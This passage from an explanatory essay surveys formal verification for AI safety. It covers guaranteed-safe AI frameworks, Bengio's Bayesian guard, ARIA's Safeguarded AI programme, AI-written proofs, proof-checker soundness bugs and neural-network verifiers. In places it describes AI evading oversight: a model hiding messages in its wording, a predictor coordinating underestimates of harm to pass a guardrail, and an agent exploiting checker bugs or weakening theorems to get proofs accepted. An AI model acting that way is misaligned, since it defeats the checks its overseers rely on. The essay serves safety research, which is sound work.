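*Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) presents a more sweeping objection, quoting a researcher, Klein, who argues that nobody can verify a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour "because you just don't know what it will do". This is too strong, because a proof doesn't have to predict behaviour in detail. Nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but a programmer can prove that all of them will be legal. The objection has more force for properties such as not harming people, which depend on the consequences of the system's actions.

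The mathematics supports the more modest reading, that the theorems restrict the methods people can use. None of them identifies an AI system that people want and proves that it has no safety proof. They do show that a safe system's generality must be limited. An agent that will run any program a user supplies, with access to the safe, is plainly unsafe, because a user can supply $Q$. Its designers have to limit what it will run or what those programs can reach. The useful question is how much ability remains under those limits.

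## Connecting a proof to the physical world

Engineers can prove that a program never sends a robot arm a command to turn past a certain angle. To prove that the arm never hits anyone, they also need a mathematical description of the arm, the room and the people in it, and the proof is only as reliable as that description. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed building AI safety on such descriptions. Its seventeen co-authors included Omohundro, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of neural networks. Critics doubt that the descriptions can be good enough for the dangers people worry about most.

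### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that others can check, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The AI can be an opaque neural network, because the verifier checks the AI's proposed actions and blocks any that fail.

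Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal definition. Let $S$ be the possible states of the world, $A$ the AI's possible actions and $O$ the observations it can make. A world model is a function

$$m: S\times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O\times S)),$$

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what the AI observes and what state comes next. It returns a set because the model may leave open which distribution is correct. A specification $\psi$ gives each pair of policy $\pi$ (the AI's rule for choosing actions) and world model $m$ a score from 0 to 1, such as the probability of an accident. The verifier calculates or estimates $\psi(\pi,m)$, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range.

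This formal version does not require $m$ to resemble the real world, but the informal definition does. It says the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, should overapproximate it. The proposal depends mostly on this requirement, and no theorem can establish that a model satisfies it.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

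| Part | Bottom of the scale | Some levels in between | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, so assumptions are hidden in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physics | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
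| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1: improvised tests; 4: an automated search for failures; 8: a known limit on how much remains unchecked; 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" argues that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A formal proof is a level 9 verification in which the bound on the probability of violating the specification is zero. The world model, specification and verifier are rated on separate scales, and a high level on one does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a flawless proof about a black-box simulator does not show that the simulator matches the physical world. A specification at level 7 would be a full definition of friendliness, which nobody has managed to write. The practical proposals fall at middle levels. One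 system can also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

### How a vague model can support a guarantee

A world model can be a sound overapproximation, which allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, so it does not have to predict what will happen.

Suppose a cart carries boxes around a warehouse at up to 2 metres per second, and the specification is that it never hits anyone while it is moving. The cart checks its surroundings every tenth of a second and takes one second and one metre to stop. The world model's only claim about people is that nobody moves faster than 3 metres per second.

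After a check, up to 1.1 seconds may pass before the cart can stop. In that time it travels at most 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 metres, and a person can cover at most 3.3 metres. If the cart brakes, or stays still, whenever anyone is within 4.5 metres, it can't hit anyone while moving. The proof uses an invariant, like the one for the water heater.

This model includes very little about people, not even where they are going or that they try to avoid carts. A more informative model might predict that a worker will keep walking at 1.4 metres per second, which would allow the cart to come within about 2.7 metres of the worker before braking. That model would be right nearly all the time, but the cart could hit a worker who suddenly broke into a run towards it.

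A vaguer model, however, restricts the machine more. If the model has to allow for people sprinting at 10 metres per second, the safe distance grows to 12.2 metres, and the cart would hardly ever move in a busy warehouse. Designers need a model that includes everything that can happen but still lets the machine do useful work.

A proof's assumptions also have to be cautious about the right things. If a wet floor halves the strength of the brakes, the cart needs 8.5 metres to stop, and the proof no longer guarantees anyone's safety, even though its assumptions about people were cautious.

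### Why guarantees may cover only short periods

In the model, a person can move up to 3 metres in a second and 180 metres in a minute, which is far enough to reach any part of the warehouse. No fixed route planned a minute ahead could therefore be proved safe, but the cart is safe all day because it rechecks where people are every tenth of a second.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using this more generally. An operator can deploy an AI for a limited time, and if nobody has verified it again by the end, it shuts down or hands over to a simpler backup system. Some systems need the backup because stopping is dangerous, such as the controller of a moving car.

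Errors in the model also limit the guarantee, because they compound over many steps, as they do over an AI's rewrites. If the chance of an error is at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a policy with a safety proof for $n$ steps stays safe with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At ten steps a second and an error chance of one in a million per step, this lower bound is about 96% for an hour and 42% for a day. The proof guarantees no more than this, though the real cart may do much better because most errors in a model cause no accident.

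Verifying the system again helps with the first of these problems more than the second. A fresh observation of where people are standing removes the uncertainty that has built up over a minute, but it doesn't help with a mistaken belief about the brakes unless a monitor detects that the cart is stopping later than the model allows. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend such monitors, which compare the model with what happens. The monitors work best for errors that show up before an accident.

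Short-term guarantees also suit some harms better than others. A guarantee about the next hour could cover a collision, which happens within seconds of the decision that caused it, but it would miss a cancer that a drug causes ten years after an AI recommended the drug.

### Tegmark and Omohundro's "only path"

The year before, the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro had argued more boldly in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI, because no amount of intelligence lets a machine do what is provably impossible. They also expected powerful hostile AIs to find whatever weaknesses exist, so a system with no safety proof would very probably have one they could exploit.

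Tegmark and Omohundro's plan begins with proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. The proof may be very hard to find, but it is easy to check. One checker for ordinary mathematics is only 300 lines long. The plan would extend this to hardware that physically can't run code without an acceptable proof, and then to factories, drones and laboratories.

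To illustrate the result, they describe terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and release it from drones. Under the safeguards they propose, the design software would accept only designs that were provably safe for humans, and the processors would run only certified AI programs. Neither the DNA synthesiser nor the drones would run without a safety proof.

They do not expect the deployed systems to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful methods, and AI would then rewrite those methods as ordinary code with proofs attached. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI could write and verify code in 82% of test tasks in the programming language Dafny and 27% in Lean, another programming language. These figures are for verifying programs and do not measure whether anyone can write the specification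 for "safe for humans".

Goldhaber and Omohundro's *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024) treats this plan as one member of the broader family of guaranteed safe approaches. Dalrymple and colleagues make a much more modest proposal for that broader family. They accept probabilities as well as proofs, want ordinary testing to continue, and allow that there may be other routes to a guarantee. Tegmark and Omohundro also co-wrote that proposal, so the two positions are best read as claims of different strength rather than as rival camps.

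### Bounding the probability of harm over many theories

The cart's designers had to choose one world model. Bengio's approach keeps many candidate theories and weighs them by the evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) examines what a guard with such a collection could guarantee about an action an AI proposes.

The guard gives each theory a starting probability and updates it as data arrive. If one theory, $i^*$, is true and its starting probability $P(i^*)$ is above zero, the data will tend to favour it, although an unlucky run can lower its probability for a while. The central lemma shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the guard's probability for the true theory never falls below $\delta P(i^*)$, however long the guard keeps updating.

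It follows that, with the same probability,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid i^*) \;\le\; \max_i \frac{P(i\mid\text{data})\;P(\text{harm}\mid i)}{\delta\,P(i^*)}.$$

For the true theory, the fraction $P(i^*\mid\text{data})/\delta P(i^*)$ is at least 1, so multiplying the true risk by it can't make the risk smaller. Taking the largest value over all theories can't lower the result either. The guard can therefore bound the true risk without identifying the true theory.

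Suppose the true theory started with a probability of at least 0.1, and $\delta$ is 0.01. The threshold $\delta P(i^*)$ is then 0.001.

| Theory | Probability after the data | Risk of harm if it is true | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01% | 9% |
| B | 0.0995 | 0.2% | 19.9% |
| C | 0.0005 | 50% | 25% |

The formula gives a bound of 25%, which is too loose to be much use when the risk is 0.2% or less under both plausible theories. The lemma also supports a tighter bound. Theory C has fallen below the threshold, so the guard can discard it and use the highest risk among the remaining theories, which is 0.2%. Both bounds hold with at least 99% probability.

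This 99% has the advantage of covering the whole future at once, so it does not shrink with time as $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ does. The risk from the actions themselves still adds up, and a thousand actions with a 0.2% risk each could easily end in harm.

The result is useful only if the true theory is on the list with a reasonable starting probability. If the true theory started at one in a million, the threshold would be one in a hundred million. The guard could no longer discard theory C, and would have to allow for a risk of 50%. If the true theory isn't on the list, the result doesn't apply. As in the warehouse problem, a list of theories is a sound description of the world only if it includes what can really happen. The guard also needs the correct probabilities after each update, and calculating them exactly usually takes far too much computation.

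A neural network could approximate them, but then somebody has to show that the network isn't dangerous. To address this, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a network be trained only to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed set of data. The data separate what somebody claimed from what is directly known, so that the network treats people's goals as facts to explain and does not adopt them. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after its release. A guardrail then uses the same network to estimate how much more likely harm would be if an answer were released than if it were withheld, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large.

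A predictor could get past this guardrail only by underestimating harm across many questions in a coordinated way. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor, provided that such coordinated patterns are rare to begin with and that training does not favour them. For example, if a disaster requires a hundred independent underestimates, each with a 10% chance, the chance of all of them is $10^{-100}$. But a single learned habit could cause all hundred at once, and the probability would then be that of the habit. The argument is therefore only as strong as the case that training does not instil such a habit.

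Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends on what the data support, so it does not cover hazards that the data fail to reveal. It also excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse. They list requirements for the step that sorts claims from facts, but do not give a finished algorithm. Nobody has yet shown that the kind of training their theorem describes meets the theorem's conditions.

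### Symbols, hardware and rowhammer

The most basic objection to guaranteed safe AI is that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal tools to check the digital design of its navigation system, but they had no proof that the parachute would open or that the rover would survive. Roughly half of all Mars missions have failed, and many of the causes were unrelated to programming errors.

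Computers themselves are physical objects, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out on the website of If Anyone Builds It. Suppose someone has proved, from the circuit diagram, that a program can't change memory cell 2. The proof is correct for ideal transistors, but in an attack on real hardware called rowhammer, the program rapidly rewrites cells 1 and 3 on either side, and the electrical disturbance changes cell 2 without the program writing to it.

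Dalrymple and colleagues, who support guaranteed safe AI, mention that attackers have used rowhammer to break formally verified systems, and they want proofs to extend down to sensors, memory and processors. An engineer could, for example, soundly overapproximate the effect with a model in which a memory cell may change whenever the program has rewritten its neighbours too often. But engineers could do this only after someone had discovered the effect, and an attacker who understands the physics better might discover the next one first.

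Both sides agree that a proof is relative to a model, so much of their disagreement is about emphasis. The factual question is how often reality departs from the best available model in a way that matters. This may almost never happen to a chip inside a locked building, but rowhammer shows that an attacker with access to a chip can cause it deliberately.

A proof also applies to a physical machine only if that machine matches the one the proof describes. A buyer can check a proof in seconds but can't easily inspect every transistor, and someone using an AI over the internet can't inspect the hardware at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware designed to reveal tampering. That hardware would itself have to match its design, so inspection and trusted manufacturers would still be necessary.

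### The DNA synthesiser

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software-testing tool with about a million users, supports formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he singled out the DNA synthesiser, saying that proving a sequence safe for humans would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology because nobody knows what much of human DNA does. Other critics point out that the most detailed simulations of living things cover a single very simple cell for a few minutes.

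Supporters have given two kinds of reply. The first is that the machine could consult a list of sequences that biologists have approved. The proof would show only that nobody, including a hostile AI, can make it produce anything else. This looks feasible, but it is much less than the 2023 paper seemed to offer. Biologists would judge whether the listed sequences are safe, and "provably" would describe only the restriction on what the machine can produce, so the dispute over this version is largely about wording.

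The other reply is that nobody needs to simulate a body. A virus has to get into human cells, so one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of those cells and reject any sequence that might allow entry. Because the test is an overapproximation, it would wrongly reject some gene therapies. The disagreement here is about facts, because nobody has shown that such a check can be made reliable. Even a perfect check would cover only one route to harm and would miss, for example, a virus that destroyed wheat harvests.

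### Modelling people

Critics also ask for a sound model of human psychology, since a very capable AI might cause harm by persuading someone. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable. They suggest leaving people's behaviour open, so the verifier must check the specification against everything a person might do.

This approach works for the warehouse because physics limits what a person can do in one second, but it fails for a chatbot. If the model of human behavior allows any reaction to any sentence, it allows a reader to respond to a harmless remark by hurting someone, so only a chatbot that never replies can be proved safe. Ruling out such reactions requires the theory of psychology that this approach was supposed to avoid.

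Supporters largely concede the point about chatbots and focus on power grids, supply chains and similar systems. They have also suggested asking a dangerous AI only for answers that are provably correct and provably the only correct ones. The AI could then give the answer or withhold it, but it couldn't hide a message in its choice of wording. Limiting the AI to questions with a single right answer excludes most of what people now use AI for. How much valuable work would remain is unknown, and this is probably the most important of the open factual questions.

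Hatfield-Dodds also objects that modern models, with their billions of parameters, are far too large for verification tools to handle. This objection mostly doesn't apply to guaranteed safe AI, because the verifier checks the model's outputs rather than the model itself. It does apply if the output is itself a large neural network, such as a controller for a factory.

His broader complaint was that building a world model doesn't solve the safety problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". He would prefer people to spend the time listing specific threats and asking why each would or wouldn't be serious. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world that might be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. This reply is good when experts can read the model and find its mistakes, as they could with the cart, but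 weak if the model is too large for anyone to audit.

They also argue, more ambitiously, that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan to seize power must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the AI's ability to predict might be as unreadable as the rest of it. A defender also has to allow for every plan an attacker might try, while the attacker needs to predict only how one will go.

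Critics' simplest demand is for a demonstration. A mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it would be a relatively simple demonstration, because it has few parts and lock-pickers could test it. One sceptic has bet $10,000 against a supporter's $1,000 that nobody will have verified such a design and made at least three copies by the end of 2026.

### What happened when ARIA funded it

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds risky research, has paid for the largest attempt so far to make the idea work. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple was the programme's first director.

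ARIA's original plan closely followed the 2024 proposal. One group of teams would build tools for writing world models and checking proofs. Another would train AI systems to use those tools. A third would apply the results to physical systems such as energy grids and supply chains, with numerical safety guarantees. ARIA hoped that successful examples would persuade governments that powerful AI should act on the world only through a verified gatekeeper.

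In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main competition for the AI training work, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded his expectations. He now expected AI companies to produce most of the necessary abilities anyway, and he thought he would probably have selected no team. The £18 million set aside for this work went to the tools.

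ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of the physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It had wanted to show that companies could offer dangerous AI through a safe, restricted channel instead of a general chatbot. ARIA wrote that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that such AI might not become openly available. The first-phase projects continued to their scheduled end. One project's team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and began testing uses with industrial partners.

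Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. She had helped run the programme from the start and had publicly defended guaranteed safe AI against its critics. Her *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's second thesis, gives a further reason for the change: an international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient whether or not AI companies adopt gatekeepers.

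It is now building free software that lets large numbers of AI agents write models, code and proofs together. Existing proof tools were designed for human users, so the new ones have to let many agents explore different lines of proof in parallel and merge the results. Other teams are working on ways to help people review what the agents produce. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as proofs become easier to produce, and wants tools that show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions.

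The first applications are in security. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now depend on. A call for proposals that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify critical components and others to attack them. Physical systems remain a later goal. For climate and epidemic models, Ammann suggests that the target may have to shift from proving that a model is correct to checking that it doesn't contradict itself.

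The thesis also turns some of the critics' objections into research questions: how an outsider can know that a proof belongs to the system in front of them, and how far people can rely on an AI's help if they don't know how well it is aligned.

None of ARIA's reasons for changing course was that world models had proved impossible. It cancelled the training work because AI had become good at proofs sooner than Dalrymple expected, which is encouraging because the original proposal depended on that ability. The reasons about open access and international agreement concern whether people would use a gatekeeper, not whether one would work.

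Even so, the change is modest evidence for the critics. People who believed in the approach had money and were free to choose what to do next, and they moved first to software, where engineers write most of the rules that a model has to describe. Dalrymple said that results come faster there and are needed sooner, but one would also expect faster results there if physical systems were much harder to model. By cancelling the second phase, ARIA gave up its best chance of finding out by 2027 whether an advanced AI can run something like an energy grid under a guarantee that engineers would trust.

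## Proving things about real code and real neural networks

ARIA turned to software when proofs about software were becoming much cheaper. Engineers have known for decades how to prove that a program meets its specification, but few could afford to do it. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core. Verifying its 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that the proofs for CompCert, a compiler proved correct, are eight times as long as its code.

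Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would make verification cheap. Models often invent things, but this hardly matters in a proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model tries again. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could complete many complex proof steps when it was new, though Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that an expert still had to manage the work. By April 2026, such work needed less supervision. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line compiler proof that took about 96 hours with Claude Opus 4.6. A comparable proof had taken several months by hand.

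### Proofs that programs will not crash

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, went much further. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests. A fuzz test generates huge numbers of inputs, feeds them to a library through a short program called an entry point, and checks for crashes. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem for each of the 239 entry points is that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write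 into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq accepted them using its kernel, the part that decides whether each step is valid. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never have covered them all.

The proofs total about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). That is 33 lines of proof per instruction, compared with 23 per line of C for seL4, and a line of C usually compiles to several instructions. The proofs also establish a much weaker property, since they show only that the program doesn't crash, while the seL4 proof covers everything the specification requires. Yet the whole project took a few weeks, so a long proof no longer necessarily takes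 a long time to produce.

Trying to prove that a program never crashes is also a good way to find bugs that make it crash. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Claude also wrote fixes. Where a proof depended on a fix, the proof covers only the repaired library, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee.

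The theorems have other limits:

- They cover programs compiled for RISC-V processors. Most phones and PCs use other types, for which a compiler produces different instructions.
- Each program runs in a single thread, has a fixed memory budget and includes all its library code in one file.
- Linux appears as a mathematical model, which has to match the real system.
- Code that an entry point never reaches may contain any number of bugs.

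Anthropic also published specifications for targets it could not prove, so the 239 are only the attempts that succeeded. The restriction to RISC-V may not last, because a week later *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) announced a proof covering everything a Linux process does while it runs one program compiled for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers.

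A more basic limit is that a program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer. A decompression program that returned an empty file for every input would satisfy the no-crash theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such mistakes, called logic bugs, break often unwritten rules about how the software should work and rarely cause a failure that automated tools detect. The October project did prove more in one case, when Claude showed that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format.

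### When the proof checker is wrong

Nobody will read 180 million lines of proof, so confidence in the proof depends on the checker. The checker's soundness is the first of Kang and Kim's four conditions, and Lean's checker failed to meet it in 2026.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, but it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the error to Lean's kernel, which failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. A user could put something nonsensical there and prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving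 a short demonstration of the bug.

The disproof had also passed Nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug. Nanoda's developer had fixed that bug a week before the Lean report, but Kumar's proof was checked with a slightly older version. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, concludes that independent checkers still work, since the false proof needed a different bug in each program. Paulson (2026) is less convinced, writing in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that the main one had missed.

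De Moura's argument is right about accidental errors. If two checkers each miss one bad proof in a thousand, and their faults are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. But an AI that keeps trying until the checkers accept its proof is in effect searching for an input that exploits both faults. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the Nanoda bug.

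In September, Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, presented a few lines that Lean wrongly accepted as a proof of the theorem. This time the fault was outside the kernel, in a function for cutting up text, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Five days earlier, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) had presented a genuine proof of 13 million lines, which Claude wrote in 11 days. Lean accepted this proof too, but it had also passed two external checkers and used only Lean's three standard axioms, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

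*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four extra kernels that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also proved it consistent, meaning that if ordinary set theory is free of contradictions, con-leche's algorithm cannot accept a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular, but a bug would now have to make the official kernel wrongly accept the proof about con-leche and then get past con-leche as well. A version in Rust guards against faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program.

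That last precaution is sensible. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), a programmer ran 105 million fuzz tests on a version of zlib verified in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they did find two bugs outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program relies on.

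### Checking that the theorem is the right one

A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving. When proofs were laborious, experts spent years on the specification before starting the proof, and they tended to find misunderstandings along the way. Now an AI can write the program, the specification and the proof in an afternoon. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this has moved the bottleneck to specifications and models.

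In one study, a model had to translate into Lean the deliberately false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$. The right answer is 45. The model's translation made $x$ a natural number, and no natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$. An "if A, then B" statement is true whenever A is impossible, so the false claim became provable. In another study, 89.5% of an agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% meant the same thing as the originals.

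In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis's version measured the shortfall with a subtraction that never goes below zero, so 3 + 3 − 20 counts as 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfied this version for every even number from 6 upwards, although they add up to only one of the 999,998 even numbers that Karazoupis checked. Six kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true.

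These failures are worse when the writer benefits from them. An agent rewarded when a proof succeeds can either fix the program or weaken the theorem, and weakening the theorem is often easier.

A proof may also be about a description that differs from the real program, as the Bluetooth proof was. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude produced nearly the textbook version of etcd's method, which passed every check but barely reflected etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code. Anthropic and Theorem avoided this problem by proving things about the compiled program directly.

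They also had specifications ready, since somebody had already written the fuzz tests. Other older work can supply a specification too, if it defines what is correct. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that generates the specification for translating code from Rocq to Lean, which is possible because a translation should do the same as the original. For a new program, someone has to choose the specification. Before proving that a queue shared by several processes is correct, for instance, an engineer must decide whether items have to leave in the order they arrived, and whether to allow for the computer running out of memory.

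A person judging a machine-checked result can therefore ignore most of the proof but has to read the theorem and every definition it uses. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) similarly says that readers of AI-written mathematics should run some tests before relying on the Lean code. The written explanation cannot replace the formal statement. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not follow the proof in the accompanying paper. That matters to someone who wants to know whether the paper's argument works, but a safety claim needs only a valid proof of the right statement.

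### What neural-network verifiers can certify

A trained network is also a program, and in some ways a simple one, since many networks do little more than multiply, add and replace negative numbers with zero. A verifier takes such a network and a set of inputs and tries to prove that every resulting output has a given property.

A tiny example network takes an input $x$ between −1 and 1. It has two neurons, $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, -x)$, and its output is $y = h_1 + h_2$. The quickest method tracks the range of each number. Both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most 2. This overapproximation is sound but loose, because the two neurons are never positive together. The verifier can get the exact maximum by considering two cases. If $x$ is positive, $h_2$ is 0, and if $x$ is negative or zero, $h_1$ is 0, so $y$ is at most 1 in both cases.

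Each neuron whose sign is uncertain can double the number of cases. A network with 300 such neurons could have $2^{300}$ cases, far too many to check one by one. Good verifiers use better approximations to rule out most cases at once, but as far as anyone knows, the problem remains intractable in the worst case.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex on experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. The researchers proved, for example, that a network would never advise a turn in certain situations where turning was unnecessary. These properties cover behaviour that matters, over a whole range of situations. The researchers could state them because the five inputs are physical quantities.

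For larger networks, researchers usually prove local robustness. Given one image and a small number $\varepsilon$, they show that no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in each pixel alters the network's label. Verifiers running on graphics processors do this for image classifiers with millions of parameters, and in competitions they have handled one with about 138 million, though only for very small changes. Training networks specially for verification makes them less accurate. De Palma and colleagues (2024) trained networks this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

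| Largest change to each pixel | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and provably robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | about 80% | about 63% |
| 8/255 | about 53% | about 35% |

Ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of the unaltered images right.

A method called randomised smoothing works on larger networks because it doesn't need to look inside them. It has the network classify many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common label. If the network gives that label with probability $p$ under noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, no change to the image of total size less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can change the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, the safe distance is about 1.16. The theorem is exact, but the user has to estimate $p$ by sampling, so each certificate holds with a confidence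 such as 99.9% rather than with certainty. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) certified 49% of test images on ImageNet, a much harder collection, against changes of size 0.5.

None of this comes close to certifying a leading language model, partly because such models are so large. The lack of a suitable property to prove is at least as important. Local robustness guarantees only that the answer stays the same near one input, even if that answer is wrong. It also suits text less well than images, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning. People want to know whether a language model would ever deceive them, and nobody can yet write that down as a set of inputs and forbidden outputs.

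### Shorter proofs through understanding

Two members of the October project, Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, had earlier tried with colleagues to prove how well a network does its whole task. Their 2024 paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used 151 very small transformers, the general type of network behind language models. In the main experiment, each network read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs.

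The simplest proof is to run the network on every input, of which there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million. The average accuracy was about 99.9%. This bound is exact, but the method is infeasible for longer inputs, since twenty numbers instead of four would give about $10^{36}$ cases.

Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, can make the proof shorter. These networks turned out to give most of their attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof therefore needs to show only that the largest number gets enough more attention than any smaller one, whichever number is in the last position, where the network computes its answer. This means checking 262,144 combinations of three numbers and assuming the worst about everything else. The resulting bound was about 98%. Even shorter proofs replaced some of the network's parameter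 tables with simplified versions, and the best of these gave a bound of about 83%.

A shorter proof generally gives a weaker bound. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that understanding the network allows a stronger bound for a proof of the same length. An explanation of how the network works lets one step cover thousands of inputs that would otherwise be handled separately. If the explanation is slightly wrong, the proof has to allow for the error, which weakens the bound. Compact proofs are therefore a useful test of interpretability research, because a plausible but false explanation of a network will not yield a short proof with a good bound.

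The main obstacle was a problem called compounding structureless errors. A simplified description of a network leaves out many small numbers with no apparent pattern. Suppose there are a hundred of them, each adding or subtracting 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically about 0.1. A proof must allow for all hundred having the same sign, which gives a total of 1. In a large network, these allowances build up from layer to layer until the proved bound is useless, even though the network works well.

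### Heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded, wants arguments that explain why a system behaves as it does, as a proof would, but without a worst-case guarantee. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). These heuristic arguments treat quantities as independent until somebody gives a reason to think otherwise.

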